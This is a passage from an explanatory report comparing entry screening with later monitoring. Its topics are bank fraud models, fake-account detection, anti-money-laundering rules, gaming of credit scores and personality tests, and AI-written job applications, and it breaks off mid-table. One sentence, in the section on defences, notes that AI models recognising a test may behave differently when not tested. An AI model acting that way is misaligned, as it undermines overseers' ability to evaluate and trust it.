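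### What an institution can see before and after opening

A bank typically asks a new customer for an identity document, and may compare its photograph with a picture the applicant takes on the spot. It can also look up the address and phone number, and check whether the same device or address has appeared in earlier applications, especially fraudulent ones. A social network usually asks for much less, often just a name and an email address, so it has to rely more on technical traces, such as the IP address used to sign up and the number of other accounts created from it that day.

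Other evidence appears only once an account is in use. A bank can see who sends money to the account and how quickly that money leaves. A platform can see whom the account contacts, what it posts, and whether people accept its friend requests or report it.

LinkedIn scores each sign-up and then admits it, blocks it or sets it a further challenge, according to Social Media Today. This means LinkedIn doesn't have to admit or refuse every applicant straight away. It also uses later activity to look for fake accounts that its first checks missed.

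### How accurately a bank can spot fraudulent applications

The best public evidence comes from a large bank that took applications online. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes eight months of the bank's data, from February to September. The fraudsters used stolen or invented identities. Once they had an account, they quickly spent its whole credit line or used it to receive illicit payments, and the bank bore the cost.

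Between 0.85% and 1.5% of each month's applications were fraudulent, with higher rates in the later months. The researchers trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two. They set each model's cut-off so that it flagged 5% of honest applicants, a limit banks often impose because a wrongly accused customer may go elsewhere. The best model caught 75.4% of the fraudulent applications.

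The researchers couldn't publish real customers' applications, so they released Bank Account Fraud, a public dataset of a million artificial ones. They produced these with a generator trained on a version of the real data with added noise. Fraud is harder to detect in the artificial data than in the real data. A model trained and tested on the artificial data caught 56.0% of the fraudulent applications, but the higher figure from the real data is the better guide to what the bank could achieve.

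The table shows what these detection rates would mean for 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are fraudsters. The first row shows a hypothetical screen that catches half of them.

| Fraudsters caught | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Fraudsters admitted | Fraud rate among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 495 | 9% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 56 (artificial data) | 495 | 10% | 44 | 0.5% |
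| 75 (original data) | 495 | 13% | 25 | 0.3% |

Even the best of these screens wrongly flags more than six honest applicants for each fraudster it catches, because fraud is so rare. A second check can reduce the harm. Suppose the bank in the first row asks all 545 flagged applicants for more proof of identity, and 90% of the honest ones and 20% of the fraudsters can provide it. The bank would then refuse about 50 honest people and 40 fraudsters, so 45% of its refusals would be correct, compared with 9% if it refused everyone it flagged. However, ten flagged fraudsters would get in, and hundreds of honest applicants would have to do extra work.

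A detection rate of 75.4% with 5% false alarms is very good by the standards of other fields. On the normal-curve assumptions used earlier, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.95. A screen with an AUC of 0.70, typical of tools for predicting reoffending, would catch only about 18% of true cases at the same false-alarm rate.

The choice of statistical method also mattered more here than in the Georgia parole contest, where logistic regression did almost as well as machine learning. On the bank's original data, the leading method, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, caught 75.4% of the fraud, compared with 69.1% for the best random forest and 62.9% for the best logistic regression. Bank account applications evidently contain complicated patterns that a simple weighted sum misses.

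Selective labels are a smaller problem here than in lending. The bank had excluded applicants only for regulatory reasons or because they were ineligible for the credit card, for instance because they were under 18, so the outcomes cover nearly everyone a fraud model would have had to assess. The outcomes can still be wrong where the bank never discovered the fraud. An unpaid credit card is hard to overlook, but an account used to pass on stolen money could remain in the data as a legitimate one.

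On the main artificial dataset, the best-performing models also flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. If the bank flags 5% of honest applicants overall, that means roughly 3% of the younger group and 11% of the older. Fraud was about twice as common in applications under older people's names. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older customers larger credit lines.

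Even if the model had stayed equally accurate, the rise in fraud over the eight months would have let more fraudsters through. A screen that catches 75.4% of fraudsters admits about 21 per 10,000 applicants when the fraud rate is 0.85%, and about 37 when it is 1.5%. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), which used more than 500,000 real applications to a large European bank, adds that applications also change over time, partly because fraudsters learn to fool the model in use. A bank that tested its screen only in February would therefore not know how well it worked in September.

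### What platforms' own figures leave out

Social networks deal with far more fraudulent accounts than banks do. LinkedIn's transparency reports separate the fake accounts the company stopped at registration from those it found later. The advertising security company Fraud Blocker compiled these reports in *LinkedIn Removed 200 Million Bots*.

| Period | Stopped at registration | Restricted later, before any report | Removed after users' reports | Share stopped at registration |
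|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 70.1 million | 16.2 million | 262,900 | 81% |
| July–December 2024 | 80.6 million | 19.7 million | 265,700 | 80% |
| January–June 2025 | 61.2 million | 22.2 million | 385,900 | 73% |

For the last of these periods, LinkedIn instead emphasises the 99.5% of detected fake accounts that it stopped before anyone reported them, a figure given in PPC Land's *Gen Z loses money to job scams*. That percentage combines the first two columns of counts, so it includes 22 million accounts that had passed the registration check.

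Social Media Today points out that LinkedIn can report only the fakes it detects, so neither percentage measures accuracy. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts try to join a platform, which stops 700 at registration, finds 200 later and misses the other 100. It would report that it stopped 78% at registration (700 of 900), although the true figure is 70%. If it stopped monitoring accounts after they registered, it would find no more fakes and could report 100%.

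The 73% for early 2025 is therefore closer to an upper limit. If LinkedIn missed another 10 million fakes, the true share stopped at registration was about 65%. Both figures rely on the assumptions that the accounts it stopped were fake and that those it found later had joined in the same period. The fall from 80% to 73% could mean that the registration check worsened, that later checks improved, or that attackers made fewer of the crude attempts that are easiest to block.

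Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts fake Facebook accounts only after they have been created, so its totals leave out the millions of attempts the company blocks every day. In a statement to the UK Parliament, Meta gave a total of about 1.1 billion fake accounts for the last quarter of 2025 and said that its automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. The quarterly total had been 1.4 billion a year earlier and 687 million in the spring of 2025.

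Meta's estimate of how many fakes remain is much more informative. In a report on its work against disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. With two billion daily users, 5% would be 100 million accounts. So even if a platform finds 99.9% of the fakes it removes before users report them, a very large number can remain in use.

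The level has apparently changed little in six years. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that fake accounts that had passed the registration checks and made connections were about 5% of Facebook's monthly users in 2019. The two estimates count users differently, so they can't show a precise trend, but Facebook's registration checks clearly still miss many fakes.

Counts of removed accounts also don't show how many were legitimate. Meta now publishes a measure of mistaken enforcement, and its report for the first half of 2026 gives an average precision of about 91% on Facebook. This figure covers enforcement in general, so the error rate for fake accounts alone could be higher or lower.

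### Comparing checks at registration with later ones

Researchers at several large platforms have published tests of their own detection systems. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes a system that LinkedIn used in 2015. It groups new accounts by registration date and internet address, then judges each group as a whole. This helps detect fake profiles that may look believable on their own but follow the same pattern as many others registered with them. The system is less suited to catching someone who opens a single account from an ordinary home connection, because that account doesn't belong to such a group.

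WeChat, China's largest social network, also tested a system that uses registration information. It flagged about 400,000 of every million accounts created each day, and more than 96% of its flags were correct, according to *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations*. If 40% of the bank's applicants had been fraudsters, 91% of its flags would have been correct too, so these figures don't show that WeChat's system is much better. Up to 4% of WeChat's flags could still be wrong, which would mean up to 16,000 honest people flagged per million new accounts.

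The most detailed test of a later check is Facebook's *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), which studied accounts that had already passed the checks at registration and login. Rather than relying only on an account's own behaviour, the system derives more than 20,000 facts from the people, groups and devices connected to it. An attacker can decide how many friend requests a fake account sends, but has much less control over how many its friends send.

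| System | Accounts tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, grouped registrations | New accounts that share an internet address and date | AUC 0.98, or 0.95 on a separate sample |
| WeChat, registration information | New accounts | Over 96% of flags correct |
| Facebook, the account's own behaviour | Accounts that passed the early checks | AUC 0.81 |
| Facebook, Deep Entity Classification | Accounts that passed the early checks | AUC 0.90 |
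| Facebook, Deep Entity Classification | All accounts | AUC 0.98 |

The last two rows show the same Facebook system, and its AUC depends heavily on which accounts it is tested on. With the cut-off set so that 95% of flags were correct, it caught 98% of abusive accounts in the whole population but only 50% of those that had passed the early checks. Registration checks remove the obvious fakes and leave later systems with accounts that are harder to detect, so the first and fourth rows don't show that checking at registration works better than monitoring.

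Even the 50% is probably too optimistic for everyday use. The test contained equal numbers of abusive and harmless accounts. If 5% of accounts were abusive, a cut-off that made 95% of flags correct in the test would make only about half of them correct. Facebook's reviewers checked a sample of the system's flags over a month and found that at least 97% were correct, so Facebook presumably uses a stricter cut-off.

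A stricter cut-off catches fewer abusive accounts. To measure how many its new system caught, Facebook had people examine 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, whether or not any system had flagged them. On average 3.8% were abusive. Xu and colleagues added back the accounts that only the new system had caught and estimated that the figure would have been 5.2% without it. The system therefore removed about 27% of the abusive accounts that Facebook's other defences had missed. This is good evidence that watching accounts after registration finds fakes that earlier checks cannot, although Facebook's own staff did most of the research.

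Monitoring can't detect a fake account until the account does something, a problem that *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) calls the "early detection paradox". Most methods for finding active fakes depend on their friendships and posts, which are what the platform wants to prevent. Repeating the same kind of check won't make an account that has just passed registration look more suspicious until its behavior changes. As a compromise, *Friend or Faux* proposes looking at how real users react to a new account before it has made enough connections to do much harm.

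Fake accounts can do harm even when they are blocked within hours. *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026) describes a complaint in which LinkedIn accused two software companies of creating millions of fake accounts to copy members' profiles. According to the complaint, LinkedIn routinely blocked these accounts within hours, but each could copy hundreds of profiles first. LinkedIn relied on a court as well as its detection systems, and in September 2026 a judge finalised an agreement that requires the companies to stop copying profiles and delete the data.

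### Accounts that pass because nothing is wrong yet

Some fraud involves accounts opened by honest customers. In an account takeover, a criminal gets into someone else's account, often by tricking them into revealing a password or security code. Better screening at opening can't prevent this, because the real owner would rightly pass. The FBI reported in November 2025 that it had received more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover since January, with losses of over 262 million dollars. The true total is probably higher, because many victims never complain to the FBI.

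Xu and colleagues point out that monitoring based only on social connections may miss a hijacked account, because its friends are the real owner's friends. Facebook therefore trains its system to recognise hijacked accounts separately from fake ones. A sudden change in behaviour is more useful evidence, but an institution can detect one only if it knows how the owner normally behaves.

Money mules let criminals move stolen money through their bank accounts, sometimes for a fee and sometimes without understanding what they are doing. Some mules open an account for the purpose, but recruiters also approach people who have had one for years. Police identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters during an international operation in the second half of 2023, according to Europol, the European police agency. These figures include only the people investigators found, so they don't show how common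 mules are. Because a mule's name, address and identity document are all genuine, a bank usually has the best chance of spotting one by looking at payments, for instance when a student's account receives 9,000 dollars from strangers and sends it abroad the same afternoon.

A fraudster can also create a synthetic identity, a person who doesn't exist, by combining real and invented details, such as a child's Social Security number and a made-up name. The first lender may refuse the application, but the application can still lead a credit bureau to open a file. The fraudster then obtains a small loan or card, repays it on time for months or years to qualify for more credit, borrows as much as possible, and disappears.

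In papers published in 2019, the US Federal Reserve cited an industry estimate that synthetic identities cost American lenders 6 billion dollars in 2016. It also cited a finding by ID Analytics, which sold fraud detection, that traditional fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants the company considered likely to be synthetic. ID Analytics had an interest in showing that competitors' models missed a lot, and its own judgement of who was synthetic could be wrong. Both figures are old, and lenders now have better tools.

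Watching repayments doesn't help much here, because the fraudster's record keeps improving until the last few weeks. The customer's behavioural score would improve every month, which might lead the lender to raise the credit limit. A stronger check when the account is opened could work better. Since 2020, American lenders have been able to ask the Social Security Administration, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match its records. This can expose an invented person on the first day, but not a thief who has all of a real person's details.

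### Why the law requires both kinds of check

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks both to screen customers and to monitor them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. Its rules on customer due diligence require a bank to identify each customer, verify their identity from reliable independent sources and understand what the account is for. The bank must also keep checking throughout the relationship whether transactions fit what it knows about the customer.

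American rules follow the same pattern. A bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, but it may finish verifying them within a reasonable time after the account opens. It must then work out what activity to expect from the customer, monitor for suspicious transactions and report them to the government, and update the customer's information when the level of risk justifies it.

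The check at account opening and the later monitoring depend on each other. A payment of 9,000 dollars may be normal for a builder and unusual for a student, so a bank that knows nothing about its customers has little basis for deciding which payments to investigate. A bank that has verified a customer's identity knows whom to report, but not whether that customer will later agree to move stolen money, so it still needs to monitor the account.

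The European Union is making banks' duty to reassess customers more specific. From July 2027, banks will have to update their information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else, in addition to monitoring transactions. Lawmakers wrote these rules to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, not to reduce banks' fraud losses, and a legal duty to monitor customers is not evidence that monitoring prevents much crime. But the rules treat a customer's identity and conduct as separate questions, and banks must keep checking conduct after they have verified identity.

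## How applicants adapt to the test

Even honest applicants change what they show once they know what an institution is looking for. Some improve the quality that the screen is meant to measure. A borrower who wants a higher credit score might pay off a card and keep the balance low, which makes default less likely. Others improve only the score. Some Americans, for example, have paid to become authorised users of a stranger's credit card so that the stranger's good record counts towards their own score.

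A score loses predictive power when some applicants inflate it more than others, because those applicants then rank above people who are no riskier. If every loan applicant gained 20 points without becoming less risky, the lender could raise its cut-off by 20 and accept the same people as before.

### A model of gaming

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. But parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a model of gaming. The institution first publishes its rule, and applicants then decide whether to change their features to satisfy it. If c(x, y) is the cost of changing a feature from x to y, and v is the value of admission, an applicant whom the rule would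 otherwise refuse makes the cheapest sufficient change whenever

c(x, y) < v.

Suppose 1,000 families apply to the school, and the number of books they own is spread evenly from 0 to 200. If admitted, 80% of children from homes with at least 100 books would do well, compared with 40% of the others. If no family games the test, a cut-off of 100 books admits 500 children, and 80% of them do well.

Now suppose that a place is worth 300 dollars to each family and a book costs 5 dollars. A family will buy up to 60 books to get in, so every family that already has at least 40 can reach the cut-off. The school admits 800 children, and 65% of them do well. If it had admitted everyone, 60% would have done well, so the screen has lost most of its value.

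The school could respond by raising the cut-off to 160. Only families that started with at least 100 books would then find it worthwhile to qualify, so the school would admit the same 500 children as it would have without gaming. But 300 of their families would have to spend a total of about 45,000 dollars on extra books.

The higher cut-off also works less well if some families value a place more than others, because the number of books then partly measures how much a family is willing to spend. If a place is worth 600 dollars to half of the families, they will buy up to 120 books and can get in with as few as 40 of their own. The school then admits 650 children, and 71% do well.

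Hardt and colleagues prove that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do here. They also show that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can do this for costs in general.

### The credit score cut-off of 620

American mortgage lenders used a cut-off of this kind. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with credit scores below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used this threshold to study how selling loans to investors affected lenders' screening. People with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so a sharp difference between their loans would suggest that lenders treated them differently.

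The data covered more than a million home purchase loans that lenders made between 2001 and 2006 and then sold. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, about twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were more likely to default within two years, by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points against an average of 5%, even though they should have been very slightly safer.

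Keys and colleagues argue that lenders checked borrowers above the cut-off less carefully because investors were readier to buy their loans. Rajan and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failed default forecasts. Loans with full documentation, for which a lender's own enquiries matter less, support this argument. The equivalent cut-off for these loans was 600, and twice as many lay just above it as just below, but default rates did not differ significantly between the two sides.

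Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that lenders adopted the credit score cut-off of 620 directly from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines, as a rule for how carefully to check an application. In data that included loans lenders had kept as well as those they had sold, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans sold did not. The cut-off remained in use in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for these loans had shut down.

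Keys and colleagues responded that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would buy. Bubb and Kaufman replied that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig also used data on both sold and bank-held loans, and still concluded that selling loans affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little documentation.

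The two sides agree that lenders checked less carefully above a score of 620, but disagree about why. Under either explanation, a lender's response to a score can make the score less informative, even if no applicant games it.

Applicants may also have contributed to the difference in defaults. If some people whose scores would normally be 600 raised them to 620, the group just above the cut-off would contain riskier borrowers. Keys and colleagues considered this unlikely because deliberately raising a credit score usually takes three to six months, while the difference reappeared quickly after two states repealed laws against predatory lending. Bubb and Kaufman dispute what can be concluded from those laws.

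Later research on Florida mortgages from 2005 to 2008 found some evidence that borrowers raised their credit scores to get lower interest rates. Economists estimated how much interest borrowers could save with a higher score, then followed their scores for two years after they took out the loan. Scores fell further among those who had had the most to gain, as expected if they had raised them only temporarily. For scores between 560 and 580, where an extra 20 points saved about 0.4 percentage points of interest, the estimated fall was only about 2 points. The economists could not see what, if anything, borrowers had done to raise their scores, so this is suggestive evidence of a small effect.

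The evidence is clearer for false statements. Mortgage lenders charged borrowers less if they planned to live in the home, so some property investors falsely said they would. These investors defaulted more often than honest investors or owner-occupiers.

### Faking on personality tests

A personality questionnaire is much easier to manipulate than a credit score, because an applicant only has to choose a different answer. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies comparing job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. The average applicant therefore appeared more conscientious than about 67% of non-applicants. The pattern changed for jobs such as sales, which suggests that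 applicants adjust their answers to the job, although they might also really differ from other people.

Most of the recent evidence suggests that faking also makes the tests less predictive. Researchers compared 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one group answered honestly and the other was made up of job applicants or people told to fake. Depending on the trait, the correlation with later outcomes was 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the second group, which left it at 64% to 72% of its value in the honest group. People told to fake may exaggerate more than real applicants do, but the correlation was also lower in the 25 samples of real applicants. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues also found consistently higher validity when people had little at stake (*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*).

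Other evidence is more favourable to the tests. In one study, people took a personality test when they applied for a job and again, confidentially, after the employer hired them. Faking could change how they ranked, but the results did not show that it made the test less predictive. Large reviews also find that conscientiousness predicts performance at work, but nearly all the research on it tests current employees, who have much less reason to fake than applicants.

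If faking reduced a test's validity from 0.20 to 0.14, an employer choosing between two random applicants by their scores would pick the better performer about 54% of the time instead of 56%. The loss is small in absolute terms because the test predicted little even without faking.

### Applications written with AI

Applicants once had to spend time tailoring a letter to a particular job, so a tailored letter was some evidence of interest and effort. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative if good candidates find it easier or more worthwhile to produce than weak ones do. Language models such as ChatGPT have removed most of the effort of writing a tailored letter.

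In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how this signal changed on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short coding jobs. They used a language model to rate, from 0 to 18, how well each written proposal addressed the job. They then checked whether the person hired completed the job with a five-star rating.

Among 8,185 people hired before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of five-star completion. Among 1,659 people hired after late March 2024, the relationship was almost exactly zero. The second sample is smaller, but its margin of error rules out a relationship even half as strong as before.

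Even before ChatGPT, tailoring predicted success only weakly, explaining about 1.3% of the variation (a correlation of 0.11). Both figures cover only people employers hired, and the jobs may have changed, so Galdin and Silbert describe their evidence as suggestive.

The time an applicant spent on a proposal predicted success almost as well after ChatGPT's release as before, but employers can't see how long someone took. Before the release, applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals. Among applicants who used the platform's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer submitted less tailored ones. Employers could therefore no longer use the text to judge the effort they cared about.

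Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same platform reacted after it launched the writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%. This could make it harder for newcomers to find work. The researchers found no change in overall rates of hiring or job completion over the next five months, so employers may have found adequate substitutes for the lost information.

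AI assistance can make screening more or less accurate, depending on which applicants it helps most. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators tried to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average, because it helped less expert writers slightly more than experts. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped the experts more, and evaluators' judgements became more accurate.

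Applicants can also use AI during a remote interview, for instance by reading out answers it suggests. The validity of 0.42 for structured interviews comes from studies that predate ChatGPT, so an employer can't assume it applies to candidates who get this kind of help.

### Defences and what they cost

An institution can keep its criteria secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often infer the criteria from its decisions. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest applicants to challenge a mistake or learn what to improve, and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

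Another approach is to rely on features that are hard to fake. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a harmful website defeats the purpose of sending it. Hardt and colleagues tested a method that accounts for how hard each feature is to change, using spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. An employer could similarly replace the cover letter with a supervised work sample. But a more demanding test is also a greater burden on good applicants, and those with more free time or money have an advantage.

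Changing the test regularly makes old preparation less useful, but the institution then has to find out whether the new test works, which may take a lender two years of repayments. Results from past borrowers can also overstate how well it works, because those borrowers had no reason to game a measure that nobody was using. For example, whether people pay their utility bills on time might predict default well until lenders start rewarding on-time payment.

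Institutions can also check some applicants more thoroughly and penalise those who cheated. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies this audit risk as a tool that models of gaming leave out. Suppose the school in the earlier example inspects one family in ten and fines a family 2,000 dollars if it bought books just to get in. The expected fine is 200 dollars, so a family will now buy at most 20 books. With the original cut-off of 100, the school admits 600 children, of whom 73% do well, compared with 65% without inspections. The school has to pay for the inspections, and it will sometimes fine an honest family by mistake.

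Observing people over time makes a test harder to game because they have to keep up the pretence. Anyone can claim to be conscientious on a questionnaire, but appearing conscientious at work for two years takes much of the effort of being so. However, the institution must admit people before it can observe them, and some will do harm in the meantime. People willing to wait may still succeed, as fraudsters with synthetic identities do. AI models that recognise a test pose a related problem, since they may behave differently when they aren't being tested.

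### When preparing for the test is harmless

An institution needs these defences much less if the easiest way to pass its test is to acquire the quality it wants. Someone who studies safety rules to pass a job knowledge test ends up knowing them, whereas someone who memorises leaked answers may not.

In the school example, suppose reading the extra books made the children as likely to do well as those who had grown up with books. With the original cut-off of 100, the school would still admit 800 children instead of 500, but 80% of them would do well. Of the 300 additional children, 120 would do well only because the cut-off had encouraged them to read.

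The improvement also has to last. A borrower who pays off a credit card before applying for a mortgage is a safer customer only if they keep the balance low afterwards.

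## When monitoring adds more than a better screen

People who pass a test honestly may still misbehave later, often for reasons that nobody could have found that day. Misconduct can come from traits a person already had (such as an intention to steal), from events after entry (such as losing a job), or from incentives that admission itself creates. For example, a cashier who has never stolen may start once they work alone with a till.

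A screen can address only the traits, although these include how well someone would cope with a setback or resist temptation.

### How much happens after entry

ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports an analysis by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), in which 88% of employees who defrauded their employers had passed their background checks without a red flag. Only 4% of cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction. These figures leave out applicants whom employers rejected because of a check, so they don't measure how well the checks work. They also can't show whether the 88% became dishonest after joining or had already been dishonest without being caught.

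Better evidence comes from a Mexican credit card for people with little or no credit history. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) matched cardholders to their official employment records. To separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of being unreliable, the study examined people who lost their jobs when their employer cut its workforce. Job loss raised the chance of default over the next 18 months by 7.6 percentage points.

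The bank had also randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to different interest rates and minimum payments. Cutting the annual rate from 45% to 15% reduced default by only 2.5 percentage points over 26 months, from a base of 19%. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted 8.6 points. When both effects were measured over the same 18 months, job loss raised default about seven times as much as the rate cut lowered it, apparently because job loss cost people far more money than the rate cut saved them. Per peso, the effects were similar in size.

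Castellanos and colleagues estimate that losing a formal job explains about 14% of defaults on the card. Ganong and Noel traced a far higher share of underwater mortgage defaults, 94%, at least partly to a life event, but their figure covers every kind of life event and a very different group of borrowers.

Traits and events can also be hard to separate. Of the customers who had held the Mexican card for less than a year when the experiment began, 36% defaulted, compared with 18% of those who had held it for at least two years. Some of the riskiest longer-standing customers had presumably already defaulted and left. But the newer customers were also 1.34 times as likely to lose a formal job.

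### Telling selection from incentives

If borrowers who pay high interest rates default more often, it may be because expensive loans attract riskier people, which economists call adverse selection. Or a high rate may give the same people less reason to try to repay, which is a form of moral hazard. A lender would respond to adverse selection with better screening and to moral hazard with better incentives, but it can't tell from ordinary loan records which problem it has.

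Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. After a client applied and a loan officer approved the loan, a computer revealed the actual rate, which in 41% of cases was lower than the rate in the letter. The lender also promised a random 47% of clients the same rate on any new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. These clients learned of the promise only after completing all the paperwork.

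Suppose one group of borrowers accepts a loan offer at 10% a month and another accepts one at 7%, but both end up paying 7%. Any difference in default must come from the kind of people each offer attracted. If both groups instead accept 10% and only one gets a surprise reduction to 7%, they contain the same kinds of people, so any difference in default must come from the rate they pay.

| What varied at random | What a difference in default would reveal | Result among 4,348 borrowers |
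|---|---|---|
| Rate in the letter | Who accepts the loan | More default at higher rates, but never statistically significant |
| Rate actually charged | How the cost of the loan affects repayment | Slightly more default at higher rates on most measures, with one marginally significant result |
| Promise of cheap future loans | How a reward for repaying affects repayment | 13–21% less default |

The promise did not change what anyone owed on the current loan, so it must have worked by giving borrowers more reason to repay. A larger discount on future loans had a larger effect. Better screening could not have achieved this reduction, because the borrowers who received the promise were no different, on average, from those who did not.

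The experiment is much weaker evidence that hidden traits are unimportant. Everyone in it had already repaid earlier loans, and the company normally refused half of its new applicants. First-time borrowers defaulted about twice as often as repeat borrowers, so a test on newcomers might have shown stronger selection. Also, the rate in the letter can reveal only traits that affect which offers people accept.

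### A model of harm

How much harm a screen or monitoring can prevent depends on how quickly the harm occurs. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 200 of them will misbehave if admitted. Each of the 200 does one unit of harm a month for a year, starting in the first month, so the total without safeguards is 2,400 units.

A screen with an AUC of 0.70 that rejects the riskiest 10% stops about 57 of the 200, on the normal-curve assumptions used earlier. It also turns away about 940 harmless people. Monitoring instead admits everyone and permanently removes 30% of the remaining offenders at the end of each month. If *m* is the share removed each month, the average offender does

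(1 − (1 − m)¹²) / m

units of harm over the year. With m at 0.3 this comes to 3.3 units instead of 12.

The table also shows the totals if each offender does all 12 units of harm in a single first act, before anyone can respond.

| Safeguard | Harm spread over a year | All harm in the first act | Harmless people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Screen alone | 1,710 | 1,710 | 940 |
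| Monitoring alone | 660 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Both | 470 | 1,710 | 940 |

When harm builds up slowly, an institution that already has the screen gains far more by adding monitoring than by improving the screen. Raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.80, while still rejecting 10% of applicants, would reduce harm from 1,710 to about 1,330 units. Adding monitoring reduces it to 470. A screen would need an AUC of about 0.92 to reduce harm as much as monitoring alone. The bank's fraud model described earlier was that accurate, but the parole tools were far less accurate.

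When an offender does all the harm in the first act, monitoring prevents none of it and only the screen helps. Many cases fall somewhere in between. If each offender does part of the harm in the first act and spreads the rest over the year, monitoring prevents more harm than the screen as long as the first act accounts for less than about 60% of the total.

The comparison also depends on how often monitoring catches people. The next table returns to harm spread evenly over the year.

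| Offenders removed each month | Monitoring alone | Screen alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,150 | 1,710 | 1,530 |
| 5% | 1,840 | 1,710 | 1,310 |
| 10% | 1,440 | 1,710 | 1,020 |
| 30% | 660 | 1,710 | 470 |

Monitoring prevents as much harm as the screen when it removes about 6.4% of offenders a month. Below that rate, the screen prevents more.

These totals leave out the harm done by refusing harmless people. Without monitoring, the screen prevents about 690 units of harm but wrongly refuses 940 people, so it is worthwhile only if each wrongful refusal does less than about 0.73 units of harm. If monitoring at 30% is already in place, the screen prevents only about 190 further units, and the limit falls to 0.20. A screen that is worthwhile on its own may therefore not be worth using once monitoring is good enough.

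The model favours monitoring by assuming that it costs nothing and never removes a harmless person. But it also understates the value of monitoring by assuming that it deters nobody and that the same 200 people would misbehave whatever happened after entry. If events later in the year lead some of the others to offend, a screen will miss most of them, while monitoring can still catch them.

### Delay and false alarms

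Removing 30% of offenders a month is fast for workplace fraud. The average scheme among 2,402 cases in ACFE's latest global study ran for about 12 months before anyone discovered it (Dean Dorton, *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations*, 2026). If the chance of discovery is the same every month, that implies a monthly rate of 8.3% if the average is a mean, or 5.6% if it is a median. Both are close to the point in the model where monitoring and the screen do equally well. The true rate is probably lower, because the study can't include frauds that nobody found.

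Employers may be able to speed up detection. ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026) associates surprise audits, management review and active data monitoring with smaller losses and faster detection. But companies that use surprise audits may also be better run in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

Monitoring checks people repeatedly, so even rare mistakes add up. If it wrongly removed 1% of harmless people each month, about 1,100 of the 9,800 in the model would be gone by the end of the year, more than the 940 refused by the screen. At an error rate of about 0.84% a month, monitoring would remove as many harmless people as the screen refuses. Institutions can reduce wrongful removals by investigating before they act, but investigations take time and money.

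### Experiments with intensive supervision

Close monitoring can also fail to reduce harm. In the late 1980s many American states adopted intensive supervision for people on probation or parole, with frequent meetings, unannounced drug tests and strict enforcement of conditions. Petersilia and Turner (1993), in *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*, tested 14 of these programmes by randomly assigning about 2,000 people to intensive supervision or a comparison group, which in most programmes received ordinary supervision.

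| Outcome within a year | Intensive supervision | Comparison group |
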